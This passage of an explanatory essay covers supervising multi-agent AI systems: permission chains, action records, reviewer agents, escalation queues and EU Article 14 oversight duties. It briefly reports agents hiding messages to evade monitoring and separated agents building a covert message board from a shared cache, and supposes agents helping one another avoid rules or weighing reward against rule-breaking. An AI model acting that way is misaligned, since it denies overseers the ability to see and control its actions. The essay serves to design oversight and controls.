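These rules work along a chain but give less protection against conflicts between agents at the same level. One subagent could still archive the 2019 orders and another could delete them, each within its own permissions. To prevent that, Dana would have to deny the orchestrator itself permission to delete.

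A subagent may also lack the information it needs to apply a limit. If the rule is to keep whatever the accountant needs, and only the orchestrator can determine what that is, Besanson would have the orchestrator apply the rule before it hands over the task. In general, the check should happen at the last point before the action where an agent or program still has enough information to make it.

It also matters where the limit is located. Besanson considers an instruction in the agent's prompt the weakest place for one, because the model may misread or ignore it. A limit in the tool the agent uses is stronger, and one outside the agent's own software altogether is stronger still. Training agents to avoid forbidden actions doesn't remove the need for such barriers, as he shows with a simple calculation. Suppose a risky action earns an agent a reward G when it goes well and a penalty M when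 it breaks a rule, which happens with probability ε, while the safe action earns nothing. An agent that maximises its expected reward prefers the risky action whenever:

(1 − ε)G − εM > 0, or equivalently ε < G ÷ (G + M)

With a reward of 10 and a penalty of 990, an agent that weighs the reward against the expected penalty will risk breaking a rule whenever the chance of doing so is below 1 per cent. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero. A barrier that blocks the action doesn't depend on this calculation.

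Besanson tested his design on a simulated purchasing task, running it 50 times with different random starting points. When the gate's tests for forbidden purchases were exact, the design allowed none. This shows that the parts work together, but it isn't surprising, since a gate that recognises every forbidden purchase can stop them all. Violations rose as he introduced more errors into the gate. He also points out that a system can perfectly enforce the wrong rule.

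He wants a record of every action that includes the following:

- the chain of people and agents on whose behalf it happened
- the agent that planned it and the agent that carried it out
- the tool the agent used
- the authority in force at the time
- the rules the system checked, and the results

The records should form a tree, with each subagent's actions listed under the agent that gave it the task. No agent should replace these records with a summary. If the shop's owner asked about the deleted orders, Dana could start from the deletion and work back to the brief that led to it. She would learn who did what and under whose authority, though she might still have to read the brief to find out why.

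### Agents that check one another

No one can read all these records as they come in, so a supervisor might have agents check one another. One subagent could check a table copied by another against the original, or a separate reviewer could compare each brief with Dana's agenda before work starts. A reviewer that had information about the accountant would have a good chance of catching the omission from the brief.

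A second reviewer is more useful the more independent it is of the first. Suppose the agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions and one reviewer catches 90 per cent of them, so 100 get through. If a second reviewer catches 90 per cent of the remainder, only 10 get through. But if both reviewers are copies of the same model and miss things for the same reasons, the second might catch hardly any of the remaining 100. Using a model from another developer for the second reviewer, or giving it different information, should help.

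Besanson is wary of using one language model to judge whether another's action is acceptable, because this adds delay and the reviewer is unpredictable in the same way as the agent it checks. He prefers fixed tests of details such as amounts, identities and permissions. Fixed tests are better wherever someone can state the rule exactly, but they can't determine whether an accountant might want an order. A sensible compromise would let an AI reviewer stop an action or refer it to Dana, but never approve one that a fixed test had blocked. The reviewer's mistakes could then waste her time without widening anyone's permissions.

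Agents might also cooperate to evade the check. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists agents hiding messages in their communications to evade monitoring as a possible failure. In July 2026, agents that were supposed to be separate built a message board out of a shared software cache, which showed that formal separation may not keep agents apart. A reviewer should therefore have its own workspace, and its objections should reach Dana without passing through the orchestrator.

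Reviewers can only help with agents that someone on Dana's side controls. Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system: those that one organisation governs, those that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. Dana's six subagents belong to the first and simplest kind, because her firm can inspect or stop all of them. If the orchestrator began negotiating with a storage company's agent, she could still review her own side's messages, but she would need the company's cooperation to inspect or stop its agent.

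Mutual checking is also relevant to whether the subagents act together. A subagent that notices another's mistake and helps fix it behaves less like Baker, who would have let Charlie walk away from a half-painted house. An overseer who wants reliable work therefore has a reason to build in some of the responsiveness that Bratman looks for, but she also has a reason to limit it, because agents that readily help one another could help one another avoid a rule.

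### An escalation budget

However the checks work, some decisions will come back to the supervisor, and she needs to know how many she can handle. The six subagents together perform 240 actions an hour. If the system refers 5 per cent of them to Dana, she gets 12 referrals, which fill the hour at five minutes each. If it refers 2 per cent, she gets about five, which take about 24 minutes.

The 5 per cent rate is worse than it sounds, because referrals don't arrive at convenient intervals. Besanson uses standard queueing theory to estimate how long each one waits. With a single supervisor, λ referrals arriving per hour and μ the number she can handle per hour, the average wait before she starts on one is:

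wait = (λ ÷ μ) ÷ (μ − λ)

Dana can handle 12 an hour, which gives these figures if referrals arrive at random and the time each one takes varies around five minutes:

| Share referred | Referrals an hour | Time they take | Average wait before Dana starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.8 | 24 minutes | About 3 minutes |
| 3% | 7.2 | 36 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 4% | 9.6 | 48 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 5% | 12 | 60 minutes | Grows without limit |

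At 4 per cent, Dana appears to have 12 free minutes an hour, but the agents wait an average of 20 minutes for her attention. At 5 per cent, she can't reliably catch up. She might then start approving requests without reading them, which would defeat the purpose of referring them to her.

The risk at the lower rate is that the system fails to refer something harmful. It has to decide which actions Dana should review, and it may be wrong about the ones that matter. For example, a subagent that has classed the 2019 orders as rubbish may not ask about them. Dana also sees less of what the agents normally do, so she may be slower to notice anything unusual.

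Even so, referring more actions doesn't always catch more harmful ones. Suppose ten of the actions in a long shift would do serious harm. At a referral rate of 2 per cent, the referrals include six of them, and Dana has time to recognise and stop all six. At 5 per cent, the referrals include eight, but she is so rushed that she recognises and stops only four. These numbers are invented, and a supervisor would have to measure how many she catches at each rate, perhaps by having some known mistakes slipped into the referrals.

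Dana can also get more from the same budget by answering questions that settle many actions at once. Answering "Does anyone need orders from before 2020?" might take her five minutes and replace dozens of requests to delete particular records. The participant view's advice about two-way questions is most useful here. The savings are also a reason to have the orchestrator collect the subagents' questions, provided it passes them on accurately.

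If a second supervisor shared the 12 referrals an hour and either person could decide alone, the average wait would fall to less than two minutes. But Besanson's default is that everyone with relevant authority must agree, unless the designer has said that any one of them will do. If both had to approve each request, each would have to review all 12, and the queue would be as bad as before. A sensible rule might require two approvals for deletions and one for everything else.

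Overnight, the agents could refer far fewer actions to Dana. Even at 2 per cent, the system would wake her about five times an hour. The agents would perform 1,920 actions in eight hours, so if she was willing to get up once, they could refer only about one in 2,000. The rest of the protection would have to come from what the system does when nobody answers. Besanson's rule is that it should refuse the action. In one of his examples, a purchase of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a manager, and the system refuses it if none replies. Dana's agents could put every deletion on a list for the morning and carry on copying. The shop might have to keep some useless records for another day, but that matters less than losing useful ones.

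### What Article 14 asks for

European law will require human oversight of some AI systems, though it leaves the size of the budget to those who build and use them. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
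- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

Oversight measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Providers can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the law's term for the organisation that uses the system.

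The National Law Review notes that these obligations were due to begin on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to certain EU safety rules.

Even then, Article 14 probably won't cover Dana's job. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that agents are not a separate category, so the high-risk rules apply only to an agent that qualifies as a high-risk system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents that screen job applicants as high-risk but lists no high-risk trigger for agents that write and deploy code. Article 14 is also meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which a shop's lost orders would rarely threaten.

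Suppose instead that Dana supervised an orchestrator whose subagents screened job applications. Article 14 would apply, but parts of it would be hard to satisfy. She could override the final ranking, but a subagent might have rejected a candidate several steps earlier, and she would never see that person's name. By the time she pressed stop, the agents might already have sent half the rejection emails. She would also have to understand the capacities of a system that writes new instructions and starts new agents while it runs.

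The division of duties is also less clear for agents than for ordinary products. Nannini and colleagues report that legal scholars see agents as a poor fit for the Act's assumptions that products are separate, risks are stable and roles are fixed. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's duties, and Baum and colleagues say it is unsettled whether writing a normative agenda could count as such a modification. If it did, companies would unfortunately have a reason to give their agents less guidance.

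Article 14 is more flexible than these problems suggest, because it doesn't require anyone to approve each action. Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight fits its requirements. For example, inspecting the agents' work against an agenda helps the overseer monitor them, and escalation triggers help her intervene. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines call for assessing complex and agentic systems as a whole. That should make it harder for a company to avoid the rules by dividing a high-risk job among subagents whose individual tasks look harmless. The Commission describes its thinking about agents as preliminary.

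Some orchestrators may remain outside the rules after the new dates. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the obligations begin, the system will generally have to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.
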